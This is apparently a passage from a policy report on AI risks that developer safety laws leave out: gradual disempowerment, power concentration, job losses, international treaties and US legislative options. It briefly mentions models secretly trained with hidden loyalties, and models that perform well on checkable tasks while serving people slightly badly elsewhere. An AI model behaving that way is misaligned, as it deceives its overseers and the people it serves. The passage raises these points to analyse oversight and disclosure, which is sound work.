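Davidson argues that if AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Those owners decide what to buy, so they keep their influence over culture, and the people who formally run the state keep control of it. He finds it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China could lose power if they had honest, superintelligent advisers to warn them. He guesses that a world in which AI is aligned but everyone still loses power is ten times less likely than extreme power concentration or a catastrophe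 from misaligned AI.

In the comments on Davidson's post, one of the paper's authors replies that formal power can become empty. The British tax authority still collects revenue in the king's name, but the king has little say in how the government spends it. Similarly, an AI system that serves a ministry's interests might reduce the minister's role to signing documents.

Another commenter objects that kings did not lose their power gradually, since Charles I was executed and Parliament's supporters drove out James II. This is a good objection to the idea that the whole decline was smooth, but part of it was. Queen Anne was the last British monarch to refuse to sign a bill, in 1708, and no one has had to fight a war to stop her successors from refusing.

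Even if Davidson is right about how gradual disempowerment would end, his view gives only limited support to narrow AI safety duties. He accepts that ordinary people could lose power through market forces, without anyone trying to seize it. Calling that outcome power concentration does not mean anyone has acted unlawfully, which antitrust and constitutional law usually require. If the cause is mild misalignment, the problem is for developers to address, but California's law would not be triggered by a model that performs well on every task people can check and serves them slightly badly elsewhere.

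Gradual disempowerment could also precede a seizure of power and make it easier. Duvenaud thinks the most likely course is a slow loss of influence, followed by a coup or something like it once machines have replaced much of the army. A safety duty that covered only coups might then take effect too late.

To address the problem of shifting burdens, Davidson suggests that the state could use AI taxes to give everyone capital once, require them to invest it, and let them spend only the returns. Their incomes would then not depend on a yearly vote. In the earlier example, an adult would need $630,000 at a 5 percent return to receive $31,500 a year. For 10 million adults, that comes to $6.3 trillion, or about 12 years of the state's revenue. Returns might be far higher in an economy run by AI, and at 20 percent the cost would fall to about three years of revenue. People would depend less on the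 state, but they would still need its courts and police to protect their property, and the plan would not make the state depend on them.

### Whether people would notice and resist

Davidson also suggests leaving most of the work on gradual disempowerment until later. A coup may succeed before anyone can respond, but a gradual loss of power gives people years to understand the problem, with help from increasingly capable AI.

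*Why do we need social singularity?* (Jedlička, 2026) agrees that people would respond, and criticizes Kulveit and colleagues for treating society as a passive audience. Their model includes feedback that worsens the problem but none that slows it. Jedlička, a philosopher at the Czech Academy of Sciences, expects people who lose their jobs or autonomy to organize against those who profit from AI. Many would be skilled professionals, who may organize more effectively than earlier displaced workers did. Countries would also take different paths, because some protect workers better than others. Predicting disempowerment might even prevent it by provoking people to act.

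This is the strongest criticism of the mechanism, and it makes a smooth worldwide decline look unlikely, but it is less reassuring about the result. Jedlička's own example is the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the factories kept their machines. Later workers won better conditions partly because factories still needed them. Jedlička concedes that gradual disempowerment could continue for a long time before unrest interrupted it, and that suppressing the unrest might strengthen the existing order.

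Good advice from AI might not be enough to prevent gradual disempowerment. Duvenaud calls it the biggest reason for hope, but notes that people often see a disaster coming and fail to coordinate against it, as with the First World War. Governments might also forbid AI systems from helping citizens organize against the state, while keeping unrestricted versions for themselves.

### Whether the vote is enough

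Many people think ordinary politics is the answer to gradual disempowerment. Brookings, a think tank, recommends stronger unions, taxes that do not favor machines over workers, antitrust enforcement and electoral reform. If citizens can still vote, they can elect a government that does these things.

Retired people are good evidence for this view. Most no longer work, yet politicians in many democracies are afraid to cut their pensions. Alaska is another example. It gets much of its revenue from oil and investments, has no income tax, and has paid residents a yearly dividend since 1982. In 2016 Governor Bill Walker cut the dividend roughly in half, and two years later Mike Dunleavy won the governorship after promising to restore it. Voters kept their influence over a state that does not tax their wages, though arguments about the dividend have dominated Alaskan politics since, much as Duvenaud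 would expect.

But pensioners live among workers who pay taxes and expect to retire, and federal courts protect Alaska's elections. A country where almost nobody worked would have neither safeguard. Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argued in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (2000) that nineteenth-century elites gave poorer men the vote to prevent revolution. If they were right, a government that no longer feared its people would have one less reason to respect their votes.

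*Democracy isn't ready for the AI revolution* similarly argues that the institutions that protect elections, a "protective belt" of civil society, the rule of law and organized political parties, depend on how power is distributed in society. For example, a union has little bargaining power if its members have no employers.

Elections could also survive while voters lost control of their own opinions. *The AI Democracy Dilemma*, in the *Journal of Democracy*, imagines a referendum that passes with 58 percent of the vote after supporters flood online forums with invented mothers, soldiers and factory workers who all speak the local dialect. Sometimes the vote might matter less. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, describes representatives who keep approving AI systems' recommendations that they cannot understand. Both scenarios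 are imaginary, but they show that the right to vote guarantees less than it seems to, because voters also need to form their own opinions and elect people who can change something.

The political reply therefore works best early, while people still have economic power.

### What the authors propose

Kulveit and colleagues suggest four kinds of remedy:

- *Measuring influence.* Governments and researchers would track how much people and AI systems each shape the economy, culture and politics, for example through AI's share of economic output, and watch for warning signs.
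- *Limiting AI's influence.* Laws would require human oversight of important decisions and tax AI revenue progressively, while social norms would favor human choice.
- *Strengthening human influence.* Democracies would become more responsive, developers would make AI systems easier to understand, and people would have AI delegates that represented their interests.
- *Aligning whole systems.* Researchers would study how to keep an economy or a state in line with human values when many people and AI systems interact, since aligning each AI system separately may not be enough.

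Limits on AI are the easiest measure for a legislature to write, but a country would struggle most to keep them, because companies and armies that rely on slower human decisions may lose to competitors that let AI decide. AI delegates avoid that disadvantage, but people would have to trust them. Davidson objects more generally that a rule keeping people in charge of everything might do harm, because handing decisions to well-aligned AI could make government wiser and less selfish.

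Better measurement would help settle some of these disagreements. According to *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026), Kulveit and colleagues' research priorities include distinguishing AI that helps people from AI that displaces their influence, and finding the thresholds beyond which lost influence becomes critical. The paper finds that gradual disempowerment still lacks a clear formal definition, even for military AI alone. Kulveit and colleagues admit that no one has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

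## Treaties and international bodies

A country that limits AI on its own can lose business, investment or military strength to countries that don't. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed limits have this problem, and so would a heavy tax on AI companies. Some people conclude that the excluded risks need a treaty. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that coordinated action on shared standards could help avoid a race to the bottom among companies and countries.

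### Why a country might not act alone

In a hypothetical case, two equally advanced countries, A and B, can each restrain their AI companies or race by letting them automate and expand as fast as they like. Racing does 3 points of harm at home, through lost jobs and concentrated power. A country that races alone also takes 5 points of exports, investment and military advantage from the other. Each cell gives A's result first.

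| | B restrains | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 0, 0 | −5, 2 |
| **A races** | 2, −5 | −3, −3 |

If B restrains its companies, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by restraining. If B races, A loses 3 by racing and 5 by restraining. Each country therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does. Both race and end up at −3, although both would have preferred the 0 they would get if both restrained their companies. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

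More generally, if a lead is worth *s* and racing does *h* of harm at home, both countries race whenever *s > h > 0*. A treaty can change that by adding a penalty *p* for racing. If inspectors catch cheating with probability *q*, the treaty prevents racing when *qp > s − h*. In this example, *s − h* is 2, so a penalty of 3 is enough if inspectors catch every violation. If they catch only half, the expected penalty is 1.5, and both countries still race.

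Countries that deal with each other repeatedly may not need a formal penalty. Suppose each restrains its companies until the other races, and then races forever. A country that cheats gains 2 points once and loses 3 in every later round, so restraint is better for a country that values each round at least 40 percent as much as the one before it. But some people expect the first country with self-improving AI to stay ahead permanently. If they are right, there may be no later round in which to punish cheating.

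The game fits some risks better than others. Racing does less harm to a country that supports its displaced workers well, so that country has less need of a treaty about jobs, although competition to attract AI companies might make it harder to tax those companies. For power concentration, the result depends on whether the points measure citizens' interests or their leaders'. If citizens lose 3 points from concentrated power but their leaders gain 1, the leaders of both countries are better off when both race, so neither has a reason to propose a treaty.

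Most countries aren't in a position to compete in the AI race. In 2025 the United States had 75 percent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China had 15 percent, according to the UN panel. An agreement between those two could end most of the race, but it would not necessarily keep other countries from depending on American or Chinese companies.

### What exists in late 2026

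No worldwide treaty on AI is in force. The table applies the six questions about coverage to the international instruments that come closest to one, and to EU law.

| Question | Council of Europe convention on AI | UN panel and dialogue | Conventions on dismissal and platform work | EU law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whom does it bind? | Governments that ratify it, and companies only through national law | Nobody | Governments that ratify them, which must then bind employers and platforms | Companies and member states |
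| What triggers it? | A use of AI that may harm human rights, democracy or the rule of law | A regular schedule of reports and meetings | A dismissal, or an automated decision about a platform worker | For example, the release of a powerful model or the abuse of a dominant position |
| Does it recognize the harm? | Damage to democracy, but not job losses as such | Parts of all three excluded risks | Lost jobs, but not jobs that nobody fills | Market power and some political harms, but few job losses |
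| What remedy follows? | Complaints under national law | Published evidence and discussion | Consultation, notice, compensation or a review | Fines, and orders to change or withdraw a product |
| Does the remedy come in time? | It is not yet in force | Warnings may come early, but nobody has to act on them | Around the time of the dismissal or decision | Sometimes before release, though antitrust cases take years |
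| Who enforces it? | Bodies that each government sets up | Nobody | National authorities and courts | The European Commission, national authorities and courts |

### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organization of 46 countries, separate from the EU. Its Framework Convention on AI opened for signature in September 2024 and has 21 signatories, including the United States, the UK and Japan, but not China. By late October 2026 only the EU had ratified it, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

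According to the encyclopedia article *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, the convention needs five ratifications, including three from members of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member of the Council, and none of the EU's 27 states has signed separately, so the three ratifications from Council members will probably have to come from countries such as Norway, Switzerland and the UK.

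On paper, the convention comes closer to addressing power concentration than any of the American safety statutes. Governments must adopt measures that seek to prevent the use of AI to undermine democratic institutions, including the separation of powers and the independence of judges. They must also seek to protect people's ability to form opinions freely, which people might lose through gradual disempowerment.

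The convention applies fully to public authorities and to companies that act for them, but it is much weaker on other private companies. For those, each government chooses between applying the convention's obligations and taking "other appropriate measures". Norway chose to apply the obligations, while Ukraine chose other measures. The EU will apply the obligations through its AI Act, so its ratification probably adds little for companies that already comply with that act.

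Governments also kept broad exceptions. They need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, though these activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defense at all. An interior minister might use AI to read every opposition politician's messages and call it counterintelligence. Other governments could object, but the convention has no court to settle the dispute. Mass surveillance and autonomous warfare, the two uses that Anthropic refused to allow the Pentagon, could both fall under these exceptions.

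Europeans can still use an older treaty, the European Convention on Human Rights, to complain about surveillance. The convention's court ruled against Britain's bulk interception of communications in May 2021, almost eight years after Edward Snowden revealed it.

### The UN's scientific panel and global dialogue

In August 2025, the UN General Assembly created two bodies on AI: a panel of 40 scientists and other experts, and a yearly meeting of governments called the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity. The Assembly appointed them in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States voting against. Neither body can make rules, and the panel's mandate is to be "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive".

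The panel's preliminary report of July 2026 discusses many of the risks that developer duties leave out. The panel warns that the concentration of AI in a few companies and countries could enable "authoritarian capture", and that a shift of income from labor to capital could hurt governments that rely on taxing wages. It cites one scenario of full automation in which output rises about tenfold while wages fall sharply. In that scenario, labor's share of income drops from about 60 percent toward zero once AI can do more than about 80 percent of tasks. Other forecasts in the report are far less dramatic, and the panel does not say which one governments should plan for.

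The panel partly addresses the complaint that nobody has to look for the excluded risks. But it cannot make developers hand over data, and it reports that even government experts mainly see the test results that developers choose to share. The panel's first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

The first Global Dialogue met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026, with delegations from 163 countries. The co-chairs' summary emphasized human rights, cooperation and helping poorer countries to develop AI, according to the CADE Project's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*. The next session will be in New York in May 2027 (Fudan University, 2026). Tech Policy Press' *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration But UN's Vision Entrenches It* (2026) argues that the UN's wider approach strengthens the AI concentration its own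 panel describes.

Scientific panels have led to treaties before. The UN's climate panel published its first report in 1990, and governments adopted a climate convention two years later. But the first binding limits on emissions, set by the Kyoto Protocol, took effect only in 2005, and the United States never ratified the protocol. According to the United Nations (2026), Secretary-General António Guterres told governments not to wait this time, because the longer AI advances without shared rules, the less say governments and their citizens will have.

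### Labor conventions

The International Labour Organization is a UN agency in which governments, employers and unions negotiate labor standards. Its main standard on dismissals is the *Termination of Employment Convention, 1982*, which governments adopted partly because of "technological changes" at the time. It requires employers planning layoffs for technological reasons to consult workers' representatives and notify the authorities. But it also accepts an employer's operational needs as a valid reason for dismissal, so it does not stop a company from replacing its staff with AI.

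About three dozen countries have ratified this convention. According to UNHCR's *ILO Convention C158*, Australia is a party but Argentina and Austria are not, and neither the United States nor China has joined. Countries can leave only during one year in every ten. The latest such period ended in November 2026, so those that stayed are bound until the mid-2030s.

A broader convention from 1964 commits more than 100 countries, including China but not the United States, to actively promote full employment. Unlike rules on dismissal, it is general enough to cover young people whom no one hires. But it sets no limit on unemployment, so a country could lose millions of jobs to AI and still comply.

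In June 2026 the ILO adopted a convention on platform work, such as driving for a ride-hailing app. It covers self-employed workers as well as employees. In *The ILO Decent Work in the Platform Economy Convention, 2026 (No. 193)*, De Stefano (2026), a law professor and former ILO official, considers this coverage central to the convention's importance. Platforms will have to tell workers when automated systems monitor them or make decisions about their work. If software suspends a driver's account, the driver can ask for a review, and the platform must involve a human appropriately.

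These rules concern how software manages workers and do little for workers whom software replaces. If a platform switched to self-driving cars, the ILO's *Convention concerning decent work in the platform economy* (2026) would not require it to keep its drivers or compensate them. The drivers could claim social security on the same terms as other workers with the same employment status, which for the self-employed may mean no unemployment benefits.

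The convention also shows how long labor treaties take. A meeting of experts in October 2022 ended without conclusions after a walkout, according to OnLabor, and the first formal negotiations in 2025 settled little beyond definitions and scope. Delegates adopted the text by 406 votes to 8, and Littler's *ILO Adopts Convention Governing Platform Workers* (2026) reports that the United States was among the eight. The convention takes effect a year after two countries ratify it, so it cannot bind any country before the middle of 2027.

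The ILO relies mostly on reports and criticism to enforce its conventions. Its strongest measure is to ask members to review their relations with a country that violates a convention, and it has used this measure only against Myanmar and Belarus.

### Why there is no world competition treaty

AI companies sell their models almost everywhere, but each competition authority mainly protects its own market. Governments have tried to change this since the 1940s. The Havana Charter of 1948 would have required countries to act against cartels and monopolies that harmed international trade, but the US Congress never approved it.

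The most serious attempt took place in the World Trade Organization (WTO). Its members formed a working group on competition in 1996, largely because the EU wanted one. In 2001 they made competition part of a new round of trade talks, but negotiations on it could begin only if every member agreed on how to conduct them. A meeting in Cancún in September 2003 collapsed over this and other disputes, and the members dropped competition from the round in August 2004.

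The United States preferred direct cooperation between authorities and did not want WTO judges to review its antitrust decisions. Many developing countries feared that the rules would stop them from favoring local companies over multinationals, and some had no competition authority to carry them out.

A few months before the Cancún talks, Bradford (2003) also pointed out in *Assessing Theories of Global Governance* that governments in such talks trade concessions on unrelated subjects, so the result may reflect their bargaining power more than any sensible competition policy. Bradford was more hopeful about direct contact between national authorities. These authorities now cooperate through the International Competition Network, which started in 2001, but its recommendations are not binding.

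Even if WTO members had reached an agreement on competition, it would have done little about powerful AI companies. Members were discussing rules against cartels and principles such as fair procedures and equal treatment of foreign companies. A developer that became dominant lawfully would not have violated any of them.

Without a treaty, a country's influence over a global company depends on how much the company needs its market. In 2001 the EU blocked a merger between General Electric and Honeywell, two American companies, after US authorities had approved it. Countries with smaller markets have less influence. After Canada passed a law to make large platforms pay for news, Meta stopped showing news there in August 2023. A company's home government can also intervene. In June 2025 Canada abandoned a tax on large technology companies, two days after President Trump broke off trade talks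 over it. A country that depended on an American AI developer for its hospitals and tax office would have even more to lose from such a dispute.

### The European Union as a partial exception

Unlike other international bodies, the EU can regulate companies directly, without national laws to put its regulations into effect. The European Commission can investigate and fine a company, and national courts must apply EU law even when it conflicts with national law. The EU has therefore solved much of the two-country game among its 27 members, because none of them can attract AI companies by ignoring the AI Act.

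EU rules sometimes influence how companies act outside the EU, which Bradford named the "Brussels effect". A global company may find it cheaper to follow the EU's rules everywhere than to make separate products. But it can also withhold a product from the EU, as Apple did with some AI features in 2024, blaming the Digital Markets Act.

The EU is strongest against economic power. Its Code of Practice for AI developers mentions the concentration of power, though it lets companies decide whether that risk qualifies. The EU can do much less about the power of governments, because its treaties leave national security to the member states and the AI Act exempts AI systems used only for military, defense or national security purposes. Member states also run their own unemployment insurance. Each can veto most EU tax laws, so a European tax on AI to support displaced workers would probably need the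 consent of all 27.

The EU can put pressure on a member state that weakens its own democracy. In December 2022, EU governments froze €6.3 billion in funds for Hungary over corruption and the rule of law. By then, Prime Minister Viktor Orbán had been in office for more than 12 years and had rewritten the constitution and changed the courts.

### What AI treaties might cover

The most detailed proposals for AI treaties aim to prevent catastrophe. In November 2025 researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants to stop the development of superintelligence, published a draft agreement for a coalition led by the United States and China. It would ban training a model with more than 10^24 operations, a hundredth of California's threshold for frontier models, and put large clusters of AI chips under inspection. The agreement could slow job losses and gradual disempowerment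 by keeping AI from improving. But companies could still replace workers with the models they already have, and the plan would not compensate those workers.

Some proposals could make power concentration worse. In 2023 Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis proposed a Multinational AGI Consortium, which would be the only organization allowed to develop advanced AI. Countries would no longer take risks to compete with each other, but whoever controlled the consortium would have no rivals. Its members would need a way to stop one government, or the consortium's own staff, from taking it over.

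Treaties that ban particular uses of AI would do more to limit political power. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, which more than 200 prominent people and organizations launched in September 2025, asked governments to agree on such bans by the end of 2026. Its examples included mass surveillance, autonomous weapons and self-replicating AI. Guterres has also called for a treaty against weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. Such a treaty would preserve one check on coups, because a leader would still need soldiers to carry one out. However, the main talks on these weapons work by consensus, so any large military power can block a ban.

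Job losses get less attention in these proposals. The closest model for dealing with them may be the global minimum tax. In 2021 more than 130 countries backed a plan to tax large multinationals at least 15 percent wherever they operate, to reduce the advantage of moving profits to tax havens. A similar agreement could help governments tax AI companies without driving them abroad. But most of the leading AI developers are American, and in January 2026 the participating countries agreed to exempt American multinationals from the plan's main rules, after Congress had considered retaliatory taxes.

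### Whether governments would restrain themselves

A treaty against power concentration would need the signatures of people who might benefit from concentrated power. Human rights treaties have the same difficulty. Oona Hathaway compared countries' records in *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) and found that those that ratified such treaties often behaved no better than those that did not. Beth Simmons found in *Mobilizing for Human Rights* (2009) that treaties did help, most of all in countries that were neither stable democracies nor stable autocracies, where citizens could use them in court and in political campaigns. If Simmons is right, a treaty on AI and political power might help a democracy in trouble, provided it took effect before the courts lost their independence.

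Governments have sometimes accepted limits on their own power in arms control treaties. Under a 1987 treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union destroyed nearly 2,700 missiles and let each other's inspectors check. The Chemical Weapons Convention also covers private companies, since it requires governments to write its bans into their criminal law and sends international inspectors to commercial chemical plants. An AI treaty could similarly send inspectors to data centers.

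But the superpowers gave up missiles because each feared the other's. A government has a similar reason to want limits on a rival's autonomous army, and much less reason to care whether that rival spies on its own citizens. Even agreements based on mutual fear can end. The United States left the 1987 treaty in 2019, and the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons expired in February 2026.

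Trade law has stronger penalties. In 2002 President George W. Bush imposed tariffs on imported steel. The WTO ruled against them, the EU threatened tariffs on $2.2 billion of American goods, and Bush gave in, lifting the steel tariffs after 21 months. The system has since weakened. The WTO's appeals body has been unable to hear cases since December 2019 because the United States blocked the appointment of new judges.

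Some trade agreements let governments act against a single workplace. Under the agreement between the United States, Mexico and Canada, the US government can block goods from a Mexican factory that denies its workers their union rights. It used this procedure at a General Motors plant in Silao in May 2021, and nine months later the workers elected an independent union. A future agreement could similarly let countries block the products of a company that helped a government use AI against its opponents. But the existing agreement could hinder AI regulation, because it forbids governments to demand a program's source code as a condition of sale, although regulators may require it for a specific investigation.

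Trade penalties work best when a violation costs foreign companies or workers money, because they then press their own governments to complain. Gradual disempowerment might not create that pressure. If a country slowly stopped needing its citizens but kept trading as before, its trading partners would have little reason to object, and they might be changing in the same way.

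## Ways to close the gaps

### An invented case

The following case is invented, but each part of it is plausible, and nobody in it breaks a law. An American developer earns 60 percent of the world's revenue from frontier models because its product is the best. Eleven of the 15 federal departments use its agents to draft rules, screen benefit claims and manage contracts. After three years, few departments still have staff who could do this work without the agents. The developer's private customers also need fewer clerks, so managers at each of 3,000 offices dismiss 12 of them every three months for two years. This eliminates 288,000 jobs that each paid $45,000 a year, or about $13 billion a year in total.

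| Instrument | What happens in this case | Kind of gap |
|---|---|---|
| State AI safety laws | The developer reports on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but not on clerks or departments | No rule |
| Antitrust law | A 60 percent share might count as a monopoly, but the developer has excluded no one | Threshold never met |
| The Constitution | It binds the departments, which may buy what they like, and mostly not the developer | Rule on the wrong party |
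| Layoff notice | Each office dismisses 12 people in 90 days, and the minimum is 50 | Threshold never met |
| Unemployment insurance | Most of the clerks get benefits for a few months, but people who would have had the jobs next get nothing | No rule for people never hired |
| Tax law | Employers save about $1 billion a year in payroll taxes and owe no similar tax on the agents | No rule |
| EU law | The developer is probably dominant in Europe but has not abused its position, and it decides for itself whether concentrated power is a systemic risk | Threshold never met |
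| Treaties | The United States has not joined the convention on dismissals, and the Council of Europe's AI convention is not in force | No rule |

The same example can show the other two kinds of gap. Suppose California asks the developer for a risk summary that the developer's contract with the Defense Department forbids it to share. California's act gives way when it strictly conflicts with a federal contract, so the contract would block the state's rule. Suppose also that the developer starts paying cloud companies to turn its rivals away at the start of the fourth year. That is probably illegal, but if a lawsuit took as long as the one against Google's search business, a judge would not order a remedy until near the end of the eighth year.

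Competition officials could find out the developer's market share, each department knows its own contract, and state agencies can count benefit claims. Only the developer can see all three, and no law requires it to report them.

### Five possible responses

Legislators could respond in at least five ways. The ratings below are rough, and the details of a law could change any of them.

| Response | Cost | Speed | Main risk of abuse |
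|---|---|---|---|
| Make developers demonstrate more | High, especially where no test exists | Slow, because someone must first write standards | Officials could reject the evidence of a developer they dislike |
| Require disclosure only | Low | Months after a law passes | Officials could learn who uses AI for what |
| Amend each existing law | Modest for each law, but a lot of legislative time | Years | Broader antitrust powers would give a president more leverage over companies |
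| Create a coordinating body | Roughly $10 million to $100 million a year | About a year to set up, longer to get results | Low if it only advises, higher if it can give orders |
| Enforce existing laws more strictly | More investigators and lawyers | Weeks for some temporary orders, years for most lawsuits | Enforcers could choose targets for political reasons |

### Making developers demonstrate more

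Brando Benifei and Carme Artigas, who negotiated the EU's AI Act, are the best advocates of a broad duty. They argued that elected legislators had already chosen a long list of risks and that developers of powerful models should assess all of them.

Nobody has a test for many of these risks. Supporters of independent verification have a partial answer. Andrew Freedman, who runs Fathom, a group that promotes the idea, argues that AI is hard to measure and changes too fast for fixed rules, so governments should license competing verifiers and let them improve their methods. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill on the most capable models, would set up this system for catastrophic risks. Daniel King of the Foundation for American Innovation calls it the most promising proposal so far, partly because it does not write technical standards into law. If the system worked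 for cyberattacks, Congress could ask the same verifiers to assess other risks.

But verifiers also need to know what counts as success. Under the bill, they would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. If a model had expected benefits of $30 billion and a 1 percent chance of causing a $2 trillion disaster, the expected loss would be $20 billion and the model would pass. Many people would find that standard far too lenient, but a verifier could apply it. It would be much harder to apply to 11 departments that can't replace their supplier, because nobody knows what figure to put on that dependence.

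A duty that no one can meet tends to become a ban or a formality. In 1958 Congress prohibited food additives that cause cancer in animals, whatever the dose. A court ruled in 1992 that the law allowed no exception for trivial risks from some pesticides, and Congress exempted pesticide residues four years later. If a developer had to prove that its agents would never make a department dependent on them, a strict regulator would have to keep the best agents off the market.

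A lenient regulator would accept a long report that proved nothing. The reports might get worse over time, because developers would choose and pay their own auditors. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, expects a "race to the bottom" under Illinois's audit law, in which auditors compete to cause developers the least trouble. Federal licensing could limit this, since the FRONTIER Act would require an official to revoke the license of a verifier that lost its independence. But an official can recognize a bad audit more easily when there is a good test to compare it with.

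A narrower extension would avoid most of these problems. Legislators could expand the definition of catastrophic risk to include helping someone seize or keep government power illegally. For this risk, they would also have to drop the single-incident rule and the minimum of 50 casualties or $1 billion, since a coup can unfold over months and kill nobody. Developers can already test whether a model helps with such plans. The change would be worth making, but it would not affect the invented case, where nobody is plotting to take or keep power.

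### Requiring disclosure without proof

A disclosure law would ask a developer to report what it knows without having to show that the result is acceptable. Four kinds of information would be most useful for the excluded risks:

- *Internal use.* The developer would report which unreleased models it runs, which executives and staff can use them, and for what.
- *Government contracts.* It would list the agencies that use its models for essential work and estimate how long each would need to switch to another supplier.
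- *Jobs.* It would publish figures on the tasks customers give its models, and on how often the models do the whole task instead of helping a person.
- *Hidden loyalties.* It would hire outside auditors to look for signs that someone had trained a model to serve one person or group secretly, and report what they found.

Forethought makes the best case for the fourth item, because a secret loyalty is dangerous precisely when nobody outside the company has looked for it. The third would require every large developer to publish roughly what Anthropic already publishes voluntarily. Under the second, Congress in the invented case would have learned of the departments' dependence while the departments still had experienced staff.

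Employees could disclose some of what companies leave out. Bullock argues that the law should protect whistleblowers who report serious dangers even when nobody has broken a law, because lawful AI development could threaten national security. For example, an engineer at the hypothetical developer might worry about the 11 departments but would have no violation to report.

The main objection to disclosure is that companies can comply without revealing much. Since 2015, British law has required large companies to publish yearly statements on slavery in their supply chains, but a company may state that it has taken no steps. Bullock finds a similar problem in California, where Elon Musk's xAI complies with the state's safety act by publishing a "barebones" framework that describes its precautions only in general terms. Legislators can reduce this problem by asking for specific figures and letting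 an agency send back inadequate reports.

A public list of the agencies that can't work without one company's models would help foreign spies choose a target, so Congress might want the details in a classified annex. Data about customers could also help a government learn which newspapers or opposition groups use AI, and for what. Developers should therefore name only the government agencies they supply and report totals for private customers.

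### Amending the existing laws

Amendments fit Tinbergen's rule that each goal needs its own instrument. Marciniak and Forethought, for example, want to strengthen the laws that deal with private power and the state instead of relying on safety tests to cover every risk.

In the invented case, Congress could let competition authorities investigate a market in which no one has broken the law, as British authorities can. It could also forbid the government to buy more than a third of its essential AI from one supplier. Under that limit, seven or eight departments might have to use agents that make more mistakes, which could lead to wrong decisions on thousands of benefit claims. Being able to dismiss a supplier could justify that harm, even though the harm is substantial.

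Thresholds are harder to fix. Congress could make the layoff notice law count dismissals over a year instead of 90 days. Each office in the hypothetical case would then have 48 dismissals, still two short of the minimum. A two-year count would cover them, but employers could avoid it by dismissing only 24 people a year at each office, or by stopping hiring.

The main objection to relying on amendments is that each has to pass separately. If five bills each had an independent 30 percent chance of passing, the chance that at least one passed would be 83 percent, but the chance that all five passed would be only about 1 in 400. In practice, a crisis or an election can help several bills at once, so their chances are not independent. Still, amendments are much more likely to close some of the gaps than all of them.

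### Creating a coordinating body

A coordinating body could combine the information that regulators now hold separately. Freeman and Rossi's work on overlapping agencies supports this approach. Bullock adds that AI may threaten national security within ten years, and possibly within two. If it does, only the federal government will have the staff and constitutional authority to respond. It cannot acquire the necessary expertise in a few months, so Bullock argues that it should start now, even if the first rules are weak.

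Bullock mainly has catastrophic risks in mind, but economists and procurement experts also take time to hire. The Great American AI Act, a draft bill from June 2026, would give the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation $100 million a year. That is more than ten times the budget of the Financial Stability Oversight Council, which Congress created after the 2008 financial crisis.

That council is also the best evidence for the main objection, because it has often noticed problems but could not make anyone fix them. A council for AI would need the power to demand information from developers, and it should be able to require a named agency to respond publicly within, say, 90 days.

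It would matter who ran the council, because a cabinet secretary would be unlikely to warn the public that the president was becoming too powerful. Bullock also doubts that the current commerce secretary would make AI safety a priority. Part of the work could go to GAO, Congress's audit office, whose head the president cannot fire. The FRONTIER Act would have GAO report every year on whether the verifiers are independent of the AI industry. Congress could also ask GAO to report on the government's dependence on AI suppliers, without creating a new body.

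### Enforcing the laws that already exist

The best argument for stricter enforcement is Italy's quick order against Meta's ban on rival chatbots in WhatsApp. Enforcement needs funding but no new legislation.

Even in the hypothetical case, existing law could be enforced. A 1984 law requires federal agencies to hold open competitions for most contracts, and GAO normally decides complaints from losing bidders within 100 days. If some departments had renewed their contracts without considering other companies, a rival could have challenged the renewals early on.

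But a fair competition might produce the same winner 11 times. The main objection to relying on enforcement is that it does nothing about harm from lawful conduct, including the lost clerical jobs and almost all gradual disempowerment. Enforcement is most useful against power concentration that involves exclusion, bribery or abuse of office, provided the enforcers are independent of the people they investigate.

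### What Congress proposed in 2026

None of the main federal proposals would require developers to assess an excluded risk, as far as their texts and published descriptions show.

| Proposal | Status | Power concentration | Jobs | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Great American AI Act | Draft, June | Not among its catastrophic risks | Better labor market data, but no assessment by developers | Blocks rules on developing models for three years |
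| FRONTIER Act | Introduced in July | Names of major owners, and limits on some federal orders | Nothing | Blocks rules on disclosure, audits and incidents |
| Senate duty of care | No text published by mid-September | None reported | None reported | Overrides state AI laws |
| White House accord | Reached in September | Companies police themselves | Companies police themselves | None, because it is not a statute |
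| SAFE AI Act | Outline, November | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Not in the sponsors' announcement | Lets states go further |

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released the 269-page Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4. Trahan said it "protects workers", according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft includes sections on teaching AI skills and improving access to labor market data. These could help officials notice job losses, but the duties it places on developers concern only catastrophic risk, with the same casualty and damage thresholds as in California.

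In July the sponsors introduced part of the draft as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). They left out the labor market data. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Like the Senate bill on reporting layoffs, it will lapse in early January unless both chambers pass it first.

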